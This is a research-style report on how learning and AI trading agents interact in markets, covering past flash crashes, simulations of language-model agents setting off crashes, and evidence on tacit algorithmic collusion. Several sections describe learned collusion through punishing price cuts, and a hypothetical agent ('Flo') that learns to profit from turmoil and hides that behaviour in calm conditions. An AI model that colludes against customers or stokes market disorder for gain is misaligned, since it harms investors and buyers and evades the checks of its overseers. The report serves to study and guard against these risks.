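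Other models use real trading data. Paddrik and colleagues simulated trading in the E-mini with categories of traders like those Kirilenko and colleagues found in the records, and their model reproduced the characteristic fall and recovery. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) adapted this simulation and added several assets and investment funds that borrow money to buy them.

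Borrowing can turn a small fall in prices into forced selling. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own money and $40 of borrowed money, and its lender won't let the fund's assets exceed five times its own money. If its $50 of assets lose 4%, the fund has $48 of assets and $8 of its own money, a ratio of six. It must sell $8 of assets to get back to five. Those sales lower the assets' prices, which may force other funds that hold them to sell too.

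In the simulations, the risk of such a chain reaction depended strongly on how funds managed their borrowing and which assets they shared. Surprisingly, more similar portfolios sometimes made the system safer. The results also suggested that precautions may work better than intervention once distress starts to spread.

These models used programmed strategies, so a flash crash doesn't require learning. The events of 2010 may have had different causes, though, because different combinations of strategies can produce a similar fall and recovery.

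### Thousands of much shorter spikes

Much smaller crashes are common. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a 2013 study by Johnson and colleagues that counted 18,520 crashes and upward spikes in stock prices between 2006 and 2011, or about 12 per trading day across the market. Each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. Johnson and colleagues argued that the shortest events happen too fast for people to respond and reflect a market where machines mostly interact with other machines. In their model, spikes occur when many programs share a few strategies and make the same trade at once.

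Speed alone is weak evidence of interaction, because a single large order can also move the price in milliseconds when the order book is thin. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) found that large market orders were the main cause of at least 60% of the price spikes studied. Fewer than 40% of the price moves reversed completely within the next 100 trades, so many of them were not errors that the market immediately corrected.

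*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the crashes to how US share trading is organised. Shares trade on several exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price at each one. A trader can use an intermarket sweep order to trade through several prices on one exchange at once, even if better prices remain further down another exchange's book. Interaction between algorithms could still matter, because fast traders may withdraw the orders that would have cushioned the price. But the number of crashes doesn't show how many were caused by algorithms reacting to one another.

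### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

On 15 October 2014, prices of US government bonds rose and fell sharply without any obvious trigger. In *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, a report published by the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2015), staff from five official bodies found that the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. A bond's yield falls when its price rises. Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but they were too close to expectations to explain such a large move.

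The staff found no single cause and no large order directly responsible for the swing. Market depth had fallen sharply in the preceding hour. During the 12 minutes, banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time they offered few or no bonds for sale in the main electronic order books. Specialist trading firms kept their gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. These firms, many of which trade at high speed, accounted for more than half the volume that day.

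Trading never stopped, and volume reached a record. As in 2010, heavy trading hid a shortage of depth. The staff also found an unusually high rate of order cancellations just before the swing and more trades in which one firm was both buyer and seller. They could not tell whether either contributed. The event shows that a liquid market can swing sharply without an identifiable large seller, but it does not show that interacting algorithms caused the swing.

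The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in the early hours of 7 October 2016, London time, then quickly recovered much of the loss. A Bank for International Settlements committee investigated and again found several contributing factors. Few traders are active at that hour, and some firms had to sell pounds automatically as the price fell, to limit losses or protect options positions. A pause in currency futures trading may have made things worse, because some firms relied on futures prices to set their own and stopped quoting without them. The five-second pause in 2010, by contrast, seems to have helped calm the market.

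### When one firm's code was enough

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 came from an error inside the firm and needed no unusual interaction between firms. According to the SEC, staff at the US trading firm had failed to install new code on one of its eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a now-abandoned function. When customer orders arrived, the server without the new code ran that function, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that the customers' orders had been filled.

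Knight sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost more than $460 million. The prices of some shares moved sharply, but this didn't require other firms' software to do anything except trade with Knight as usual. Testing Knight's faulty server on its own could have revealed the problem. The seller's program in 2010, by contrast, seems to have followed its 9% rule correctly.

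### How much do these events reveal about learning controllers?

Several of the failures required only fixed, hand-written rules, such as the 9% target, the automatic pauses and Knight's abandoned function. Some high-frequency traders may have used learned forecasts or policies, but the trading records identify accounts and don't show what code each account ran.

Hammond and colleagues cite research on the 2010 crash when they warn that errors which are acceptable in isolation could compound in networks of AI agents. The 9% rule illustrates the concern, since it might work well on a calm day. A frozen neural network that had learned to sell a fixed share of volume would have the same weakness, and if it was trained only on calm days, its training data might not include an almost empty order book. Training could also help, because a reward that included the sale price would give a learning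 program an incentive to slow down when prices fell, which the 2010 program lacked.

None of these events tested either possibility or showed whether traders that keep learning from one another become unstable. Simulated markets, including recent ones in which language models trade, offer a more direct test.

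## What would many AI trading agents do in a shock?

In one detailed simulation, a few hundred AI trading agents were enough to turn a modest fall in a thinly traded stock into a flash crash. The size of the effect depended on which language model the agents used and how they placed their orders. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions over many steps. Unlike the program that sold futures in 2010, it can read a news report and choose a response that nobody programmed in advance. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, because few agents yet trade on their own in the markets that matter most to the financial system.

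### How far AI agents trade today

Professional trading firms have been cautious about using AI. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) cites a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical methods rather than neural networks. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

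The newest UK figures come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the financial firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. These percentages cover financial businesses in general, so they don't show how many of the agents trade.

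Private investors may be moving faster. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, note that the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. That number doesn't show how much money the agents control or how often they trade. Wang and Saxena are more concerned that people who build trading agents copy a few published designs, which share language models and news feeds. One piece of news could then reach many agents at once, and they could respond in similar ways.

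### From a model's answers to a market

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models react to bad news and falling prices. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each received 108 descriptions of an account holding 300 shares and had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied in three ways that matter in a crash:

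- The share price had changed by between −6% and +6% over the past five minutes.
- The shares were either newly bought or already worth 3% less than they had cost.
- The news feed was either empty or carried an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

Each model gave nine answers for every combination, three for each of three stocks. DeepSeek and Gemini always sold after the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

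Without the report, the models behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in eight of nine cases when the price had fallen by 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its shares were new, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one stock worth $100 a share. Each agent holds 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every four minutes, roughly how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes in its fastest configuration. The agents start their cycles at different times. Each follows a fixed policy in which it buys, sells or holds with the same frequencies as the real model did in the same situation, and the simulation interpolates for situations between those measured.

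Value traders oppose the agents by buying when the price is below $100 and selling when it is above. The market thins out when prices swing, so the same order can move the price up to five times as far. Wang and Saxena call a fall to at least 5% below the stock's value a flash crash, and a fall to at least 10% below it a severe one.

### From 100 to 300 agents

Without agents, the false report lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it led to a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as value traders bought.

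These populations held between 30,000 and 90,000 shares. The same market could absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a fall of only 2.6%. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to speed, since all the agents sell all their shares within one four-minute cycle.

A rough calculation suggests that bunching matters too. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the stock is underpriced. Steady selling of 200 shares a second therefore lowers the price by about 2.5%, to $97.50, where value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. The simulated fall is similar, at 2.6%. After the false report, which reaches 14 in every 15 agents, 200 DeepSeek agents sell about 233 shares a second. Steady selling at that rate would lower the price by only about 2.9%.

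But the agents' orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares, and several may arrive almost together. One block moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a thin one. When Wang and Saxena removed the thinning, 200 agents no longer caused flash crashes, but 400 still caused one in every run.

### Crashes without false news

The agents can also cause a crash without any false news if their model leads them to sell when prices fall. An ordinary sale by someone else lowers the price, which leaves some agents' holdings worth less than they paid. Those agents sell, the price falls further, and more agents sell.

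Wang and Saxena tested this with the sale of 120,000 shares. With 200 DeepSeek agents in the market, the 2.6% fall became a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents, in 94%. With 800, almost every run had a severe crash. Luna agents made no difference because they ignore price changes.

A larger sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes imitated the 2010 crash and lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%. It reached 17.3% when there were 400 agents and 23.7% when there were 800. The 400 agents left their own investors 6.9% worse off than if the investors had kept their shares.

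Gemini agents did little harm in small numbers, but 600 of them turned the smaller sale into a flash crash in 58% of runs, and 800 did so in 92%. This happened even though they bought part of the dip, which might be expected to steady the market. These crash rates are fragile because they depend on a handful of sell answers. To test how much depended on chance, Wang and Saxena repeatedly redrew the nine answers for each situation at random. The share of runs with a crash then ranged from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents. The finding for 400 DeepSeek agents in the larger crash is much firmer, because the fall stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%.

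The agents also overreacted to true news. When the stock's real value dropped by 8%, a group of 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value. Their investors lost 4 to 6 percentage points more than investors who kept their shares.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time. The table gives the main results for DeepSeek agents. The first row differs slightly from the earlier figures because it comes from fewer runs.

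| Setting | Runs that crash after the false report, 200 agents | Same, 400 agents | Fall from the larger sale, no agents | Same, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
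| Half as much buying and selling by value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Three language models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on how they trade. Splitting sales and varying cycle lengths are both realistic changes, since execution programs routinely break up large orders and agents from different developers don't share a clock. With varied cycles, a crash after the false report was rare with 400 agents but occurred in 97% of runs with 600. Each of these changes raised the threshold, but crashes still occurred with enough agents. Wang and Saxena did not report a test that combined the changes, though a real population would probably have all of them at once.

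Agents running any of the three models sold on the false report, so a mixed population crashed about as often as one running DeepSeek alone. But mixing models made the larger price shock less severe, because a third of the agents ran Luna and ignored falling prices.

Prompts also changed the outcome. Wang and Saxena added one sentence telling each model that its investor was, for example, a conservative retiree or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. Fewer agents then sold in response to the report. But Luna, which had been harmless in the price shocks, sold into falls whenever it had the momentum instruction. With 400 Luna agents split among five personalities, the smaller sale caused a flash crash in every run, whereas before it had caused none. Testing the language model without its owner's instruction would have missed this problem.

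The value traders are an important simplification because they always know what the stock is worth and keep buying however far it falls. Real buyers may hesitate or run out of money, as in 2010, which would make a crash worse. But the model also leaves out other investors who might buy at a large discount. Doubling the value traders' activity kept 400 DeepSeek agents from turning the smaller sale into a serious fall.

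The simulated stock is also thinly traded. In deeper markets, the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, though those accounts would all have to trade one stock on one model's decisions. That condition is demanding because each simulated investor holds about $30,000 of the same stock, while real accounts spread their money over many stocks.

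To check the table of measured answers, Wang and Saxena also let Luna itself make each agent's decisions in the ten minutes after the false report. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents, as it had with the measured frequencies. This supports the result for news but is weak evidence about the spiral of falling prices and further sales, because Luna hardly reacts to prices.

### Trading pauses and hard limits

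US exchanges already have an automatic pause, called Limit Up-Limit Down, for trading in large stocks. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the pause never started after the false report. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, which kept lowering the limit. In the larger crash, the pause started about twice per run and reduced the damage, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall.

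Wang and Saxena compared this with two controls inside the agents' own trading software. If the price falls unusually fast within a minute, a fixed rule freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes without consulting the language model. The other control is a pair of hard limits, which cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.

| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Average deepest fall after the false report | After the smaller sale | After the larger sale |
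|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In all 15 market settings that Wang and Saxena tried, the freeze and hard limits together kept the fall within about one percentage point of the fall without agents. The hard limits alone worked less well after the false report because agents sold before they had lost anything.

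The outcome depended heavily on what agents had to do when they reached the loss limit. A stop-loss order, which many investors use, sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading ban with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents over their thresholds, and those agents' sales did the same to more agents. A stop-loss may protect one investor, but when hundreds of accounts use the same rule, it creates a chain of forced selling like the one among indebted funds.

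The freeze also interrupts trading when the market is calm. With 400 Gemini agents, whose own purchases move the price, this happened 2.4 times in an average calm hour, and a less sensitive threshold reduced it to 1.5. With DeepSeek agents, the less sensitive threshold reduced it from 0.6 to 0.2.

In the simulation, the freeze also works partly because it blocks agents that are mostly selling, while the value traders continue to buy. The firms' own pauses in 2010 removed buyers instead. If AI agents supplied most of a market's buy orders, freezing them all at once could make a fall worse.

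Rules for conventional trading programs already require similar controls. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits, and firms in the European Union must be able to cancel all their programs' waiting orders at once. Wang and Saxena found no stop-loss or position limit outside the language model in any of the seven academic agent designs whose code they examined. As released, none of the seven could send orders to a broker, so the missing controls become dangerous only when someone connects the software to a real account.

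### Other simulated markets

Wang and Saxena describe several experiments in which language models made similar trading mistakes, though these results don't by themselves show that a market would crash. Ross and colleagues gave language-model traders the same misleading commentary in a simulated market, and the traders mispriced the asset together. More capable models acted more alike, so improving the models may not make their trading more varied. In another simulation, traders connected by a social network produced price bubbles.

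In an experiment with a prediction market, where participants bet on future events, ten AI forecasters provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If each forecaster's errors were equally large, this would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.7 between their errors. Adding more agents of the same kind would then provide very little new information.

Traders trained by reinforcement learning may weaken a market before any shock occurs. Hall cites a simulation in which such traders learned to collude, and their collusion reduced liquidity.

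The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are building their own market simulation, called Project Logos. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in it. Breeden says the project aims to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, meaning that agents copy one another or make the same trades. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank cited this kind of testing when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see". Public accounts of the project give no results yet, so it neither supports nor contradicts Wang and Saxena's findings.

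### What central banks expect

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI agents as they have improved, though it still describes the risk as a future one. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

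According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is still limited. But it warns that agents responding to similar information could make both deposits and investments move faster, even if each agent works as intended. Banks and regulators would then have less time to react. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give their agents more authority.

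Breeden raised the possibility of a guardrail that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that its trigger would need careful design, since the existing exchange pause did not activate during the crash that followed the false report. Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy aims such as market stability.

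Hall's 2024 speech gives the fullest account of how learning itself might make markets less stable. It describes a thought experiment about two trading programs, "Val" and "Flo". Val estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. If it outperforms human traders, investors will move money to it and to similar programs, and less successful approaches will disappear. As more money follows the same strategy, profits shrink, and firms may borrow more to keep their returns up. Prices would be accurate in normal times, but an unfamiliar shock could hit all the programs together.

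Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that nearly collapsed in 1998 after many rivals had adopted similar methods. But Hall treats the outcome as uncertain, because different training data and time horizons could keep AI traders diverse, and new models might make markets more resilient at first.

Flo predicts what other traders will do and profits from their orders. Hall worries that Flo might learn that turmoil is profitable and then act to increase it. This tendency could go unnoticed on a normal day, so Hall recommends testing such programs together with other learning traders and searching for shocks that would reveal hidden behaviour.

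*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned again in November 2026 that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Wang and Saxena's simulation can't test the danger Flo represents, because its agents never learn from their results. The agents' panic selling cost their owners money, so training on profits might discourage it if the training included crashes. The same training would reinforce Flo's behaviour, because Flo gains when other traders lose.

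## Can learning controllers settle into an outcome that harms everyone else?

Learning controllers can settle into an outcome that profits them and harms their customers or other traders, and in simulations they often do. Checking only for stability would not reveal the problem, because prices in such a market may hardly move. Economists call this tacit collusion when participants sustain it without agreement or communication. Most of the evidence comes from programs that learned side by side for a very long time. The best-known field study, of German petrol stations, fits the same pattern but can't show what the stations' software had learned.

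### How a threat can hold up a price

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them $1 each to supply, and 1,000 people might each buy from one shop or neither. The customer numbers and profits below come from the demand formula of a simulated market that *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used and later researchers adopted. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the competitive price in this market as 1.47 and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit as 1.93.

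| Situation | Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's customers | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $1.47 | $1.47 | 471 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | $1.93 | $1.93 | 365 | $337 | $337 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.93 | 624 | $412 | $200 |

When both shops charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. When both charge $1.93, each earns 50% more, while about 210 people stop buying and the remaining customers pay about 45 cents more. But either shop could then earn an extra $75 by cutting its price to $1.66. If the other shop never responded, the cut would remain profitable, so the high price would not last.

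Suppose both shops follow a simple rule: charge $1.93, but if either shop cut its price in the last period, both charge $1.47 for one period and then return to $1.93. A cut still earns the shop an extra $75, but it loses $114 in the next period, so cutting is no longer profitable unless the shop values the next period's profit at less than about two thirds of today's. Neither shop needs a further threat to make it carry out the punishment, because $1.47 is its best reply when the other charges $1.47. The shops don't have to communicate, as long as each can see the other's last price.

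### What pricing programs learned

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs would find such rules by trial and error. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. In every session, the same two programs faced each other until their behaviour stabilised.

The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the level that would maximize their joint profit. They learned to punish price cuts for a limited time and then return gradually to the old price. Nobody had told them to do this, and they had no prior knowledge of the market. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

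Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, gives a figure of about a million. If a seller changed its price once an hour, a million periods would last more than a century. Q-learning is slow partly because it updates its estimate for only one combination of past prices and new price at a time. Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices. An update for one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the program experiments more where it is less certain.

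With this method, two sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. Across 100 runs, they gained an average of about 30% of the difference between competitive profit and the highest joint profit, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 60%. In the two-shop example, the average would give each shop about $257.

To find out what supported these profits, Frick switched off learning and made one seller cut its price for one period to the price that would earn it the most in that period. In 36% of these tests, the cut was unprofitable over the following 100 periods. The other seller punished it with a low price, and then both raised their prices back up in small matching steps. When the seller repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83% of them stayed unprofitable.

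A failed price cut is evidence of collusion only when prices are also high. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and a cut had little to gain, 41% of cuts were unprofitable, which is even higher than the 36%. In the 64% of tests where the cut did raise profit, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, so a seller would have had little reason to make it. The level of profit is also weak evidence of collusion. By Frick's benchmark, sellers that priced uniformly across the allowed range would gain about 40%, more than the average pair of trained programs.

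### Two routes to collusion among traders

Traders can profit together by each buying less, even though they don't set prices directly. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at $100 is really worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $108, and each makes $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $106 and each makes $18,000. Either could then make $20,250 by buying 4,500 instead, which would cut the other's profit to $13,500. Collusion leaves the price further from the asset's real value, so anyone who relies on the price is worse informed.

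Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a more detailed version of this market with Q-learning traders. Other people's random orders also move the price, so it is harder for a trader to work out what its rival did. A third group of investors responds to the price but ignores news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price, weighing the cost of holding assets against the risk of mispricing them. In these simulations, the learning traders earned profits above the competitive level in a wide range of conditions, and they did so in two ways.

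The first route is punishment, as with the two shops. It appeared when random orders were small and many investors ignored news, so that the last price revealed whether somebody had traded aggressively. In one such market, the traders made about 10% more than competitive profits, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When Dou and colleagues disturbed the price, the traders ignored very small disturbances, but larger ones set off a burst of aggressive trading that lasted about two periods and was similar in size however large the disturbance. When the researchers removed the last price from the traders' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the traders were using the price to detect and punish aggressive trading.

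The second route is a learning bias that all the traders share. Suppose a trader places a large buy order just as random orders also push the price up. It loses heavily, lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If random orders instead push the price down, the trader makes a large profit and raises its estimate too far. It then keeps placing large orders, and further experience corrects the mistake, so only the pessimistic errors last. These errors affect large orders most because their results vary most, so every trader becomes too cautious. Since cautious trading by everyone raises everyone's profit, the result resembles a cartel.

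Dou and colleagues distinguished the two routes by forcing one trader to trade more aggressively for a single period. On both routes, that trader gained and the other lost, but the traders' later behavior depended on the route.

| Random orders | Investors who ignore news | What sustains the extra profit | After one trader is forced to trade harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Many | Punishment | Both trade hard in the next period, then ease off |
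| Large | Many | Shared learning bias | The other trader doesn't react, and the first goes back to its old orders |
| Small or large | Few | Shared learning bias | The same |

When few investors ignore news, the market maker concentrates on pricing the asset correctly, so informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know. The price then reveals too little for punishment to work. According to an earlier version of the paper, the extra profit under punishment comes mainly from investors who ignore news, while under the learning bias it comes mainly from the people behind the random orders.

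More noise therefore weakens the first route and strengthens the second. When many investors ignored news, the extra profit was highest with very small or very large random orders and lowest in between. A regulator who tried to disrupt punishment by making prices harder to read might only move the traders from the first route to the second.

Lillo and Macrì (2026) found a similar result for a different trading task in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*. Two neural-network traders each had to sell a large holding of the same asset. Each had a reason to sell before the other's sales lowered the price, but the strategies they learned came close to the best joint outcome. The result held even when the market was calmer or more volatile than in training.

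### Auctions that settle on low bids

In the model by Paes Leme and colleagues, autobidders stopped cycling when ad auctions used a first-price rule, which makes winners pay their own bids. But this rule can hurt the seller when the bidders are Q-learning programs that maximise profit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that in first-price auctions without extra feedback, these programs settled on bids below what the item was worth to them, which they did not do in second-price auctions.

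Suppose an item is worth $1 to each of two bidders, bids go up in steps of 5 cents, and the rival bids 20 cents. In a first-price auction, the best reply is 25 cents, since a higher bid would win the same item but pay more. Bidders that outbid each other by only one step can return to low bids after experimenting. In a second-price auction, a bid of 25 cents and a bid of $1 both win at a price of 20 cents, so bidders have no incentive to keep their bids low.

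Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that bidding became more competitive when the auction told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A bidder can then work out how its other possible bids would have done without trying them. But similar feedback made bids oscillate in the example with one long advert and two short ones, so a platform would need to test the feedback for both weak competition and oscillation.

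### Collusion or a shared mistake?

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how traders can have a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement or intent. The objection matters in law, because antitrust cases usually depend on proof of an agreement, but it matters less to customers, who pay the same price either way.

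A more substantial objection is that the programs may simply have failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues take this seriously, pointing to older experiments in which programs with no memory, which could not have punished anyone, competed even less than programs with memory. They argue that high prices count as collusion only if a reward-and-punishment scheme supports them. Without one, a seller could profit by undercutting, and companies would soon replace software that missed such an easy gain.

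*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows how easily such a mistake can arise among simple learners that only track how well each price has done. Two identical learners that follow a rule with no randomness always end up with high prices, because they choose the same price at the same time. They compare "both high" with "both low" and never see what happens when one undercuts the other. For a broad class of learners that keep some randomness in their choices, high prices never survive in the long run.

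Other results depend on how the programs explore. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports that basic Q-learners can fall into cycles of cooperation without learning any punishments, but that either careful exploration or estimating what other actions would have earned removes the effect. More advanced learning does not reliably prevent collusion, since some of Frick's programs, which were more advanced than Q-learning, still learned to punish. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, the method used to train the mobile-network apps. It reached over 80% of the possible gain in around 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices whatever the other seller did.

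A seller that cuts its price after a rival does may not be punishing the rival. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that a seller which answers a price cut with its own most profitable price is just competing. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a learner cut its price even after the researchers forced its rival to raise prices, which suggests that it was reacting to any change. Banerjee cites a similar finding for Q-learning sellers like those of Calvano and colleagues. But in Banerjee's own experiment, with neural networks that tracked the direction of recent price changes, sellers followed rises and punished cuts. They settled at a price of 1.65, about 12% above the competitive level, so at least some learned strategies follow the pattern that collusion theory predicts.

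The distinction also affects how long high prices would last. If they came from a shared mistake, a rival with better software could exploit it, whereas a working punishment would deter that rival. Dou and colleagues argued in the earlier version of their paper that traders might not upgrade, because their rivals would then upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems optimistic for the traders, since each firm would have to give up an immediate gain and trust the others to do the same.

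### Training together and training apart

The main results come from programs that trained against each other and were then tested with the same partner. Lillo and Macrì changed the market's volatility after training, but not the partner. Independently trained controllers would face partners they had not trained with.

Frick's runs suggest why this could matter, because different pairs settled at different prices. Some pairs also had a second resting point near the competitive price, which they reached after a large price cut. If sellers from two such pairs met, one might treat the other's normal price as a cut and punish it. Like the players in the lever game, both could have sound strategies that don't fit together. Frick leaves this kind of rematching for future research. Separate training might weaken the shared learning bias less, since a trader that has become timid through bad luck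 doesn't need a partner who knows the same convention. This is a guess based on the mechanism, and Dou and colleagues didn't test it.

Companies could instead let their programs learn from each other in the real market, but the length of training is a problem. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, the traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision per millisecond, that is between about six hours and eight and a half years of trading on a US exchange. The lower figure is plausible for very fast traders, but only if the market and all the competing programs stay much the same throughout. A program also loses real money whenever it tries a bad action.

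The simulated programs were also unusually alike. Dou and colleagues gave all the traders in their main experiments the same algorithm and settings, and called this uniformity "instrumental, though not necessary" for both routes. Pastushkov's *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes work by Cartea and colleagues in which high prices seemed to require that competitors use the same algorithm and start at the same time. The high prices disappeared with five or more competitors. Cartea and colleagues concluded that the outcome was very unlikely in financial markets.

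Pastushkov disagrees, having found the effect in a simulated exchange with 100 traders, but those traders also all used one learning method. Pastushkov also cites a study in which sellers with different algorithms reached high prices, provided that one of them could account for how the others learned and steer them. So collusion doesn't require identical software, but the known routes to it are more demanding without it. Companies may end up with similar software anyway by buying from the same supplier. Dorner considered this kind of arrangement a more pressing concern for lawmakers than programs that learn to collude by themselves.

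### The petrol stations

Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both had adopted the software. Margins did not change for local monopolies. Frick adds that margins did not change significantly when only one of two competitors adopted the software, and that the increase built up over a couple of years. A margin is only the part of the price above cost, so a 28% rise would take a station from 8 cents a litre to about 10.

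The comparison with monopolies is the most persuasive evidence, because if the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, monopolies should have gained too. The gradual increase in margins also looks like learning.

But Assad and colleagues did not know which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent changes or quicker reactions to rivals, so they may have misclassified some stations. Stations that chose to adopt the software may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their margins. To reduce this second problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict adoption at the station. This helps only if the brand's decision had no other effect on local margins, which is hard to prove.

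Even if the software caused the increase, the study can't show how. Banerjee notes that the stations' pricing software relied on neural networks, but prices alone don't reveal whether those networks had learned to punish price cuts, shared a bias or followed a matching rule that someone wrote. The increase also came sooner than the simulations would suggest. Margins rose within a couple of years, whereas Frick's programs would need about six years of hourly prices and Q-learning would need more than a century. The software may have learned from older data or started with rules from its developers, and either way it did not learn as the simulated sellers did.

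## How much of this carries over to AI agents in common environments?

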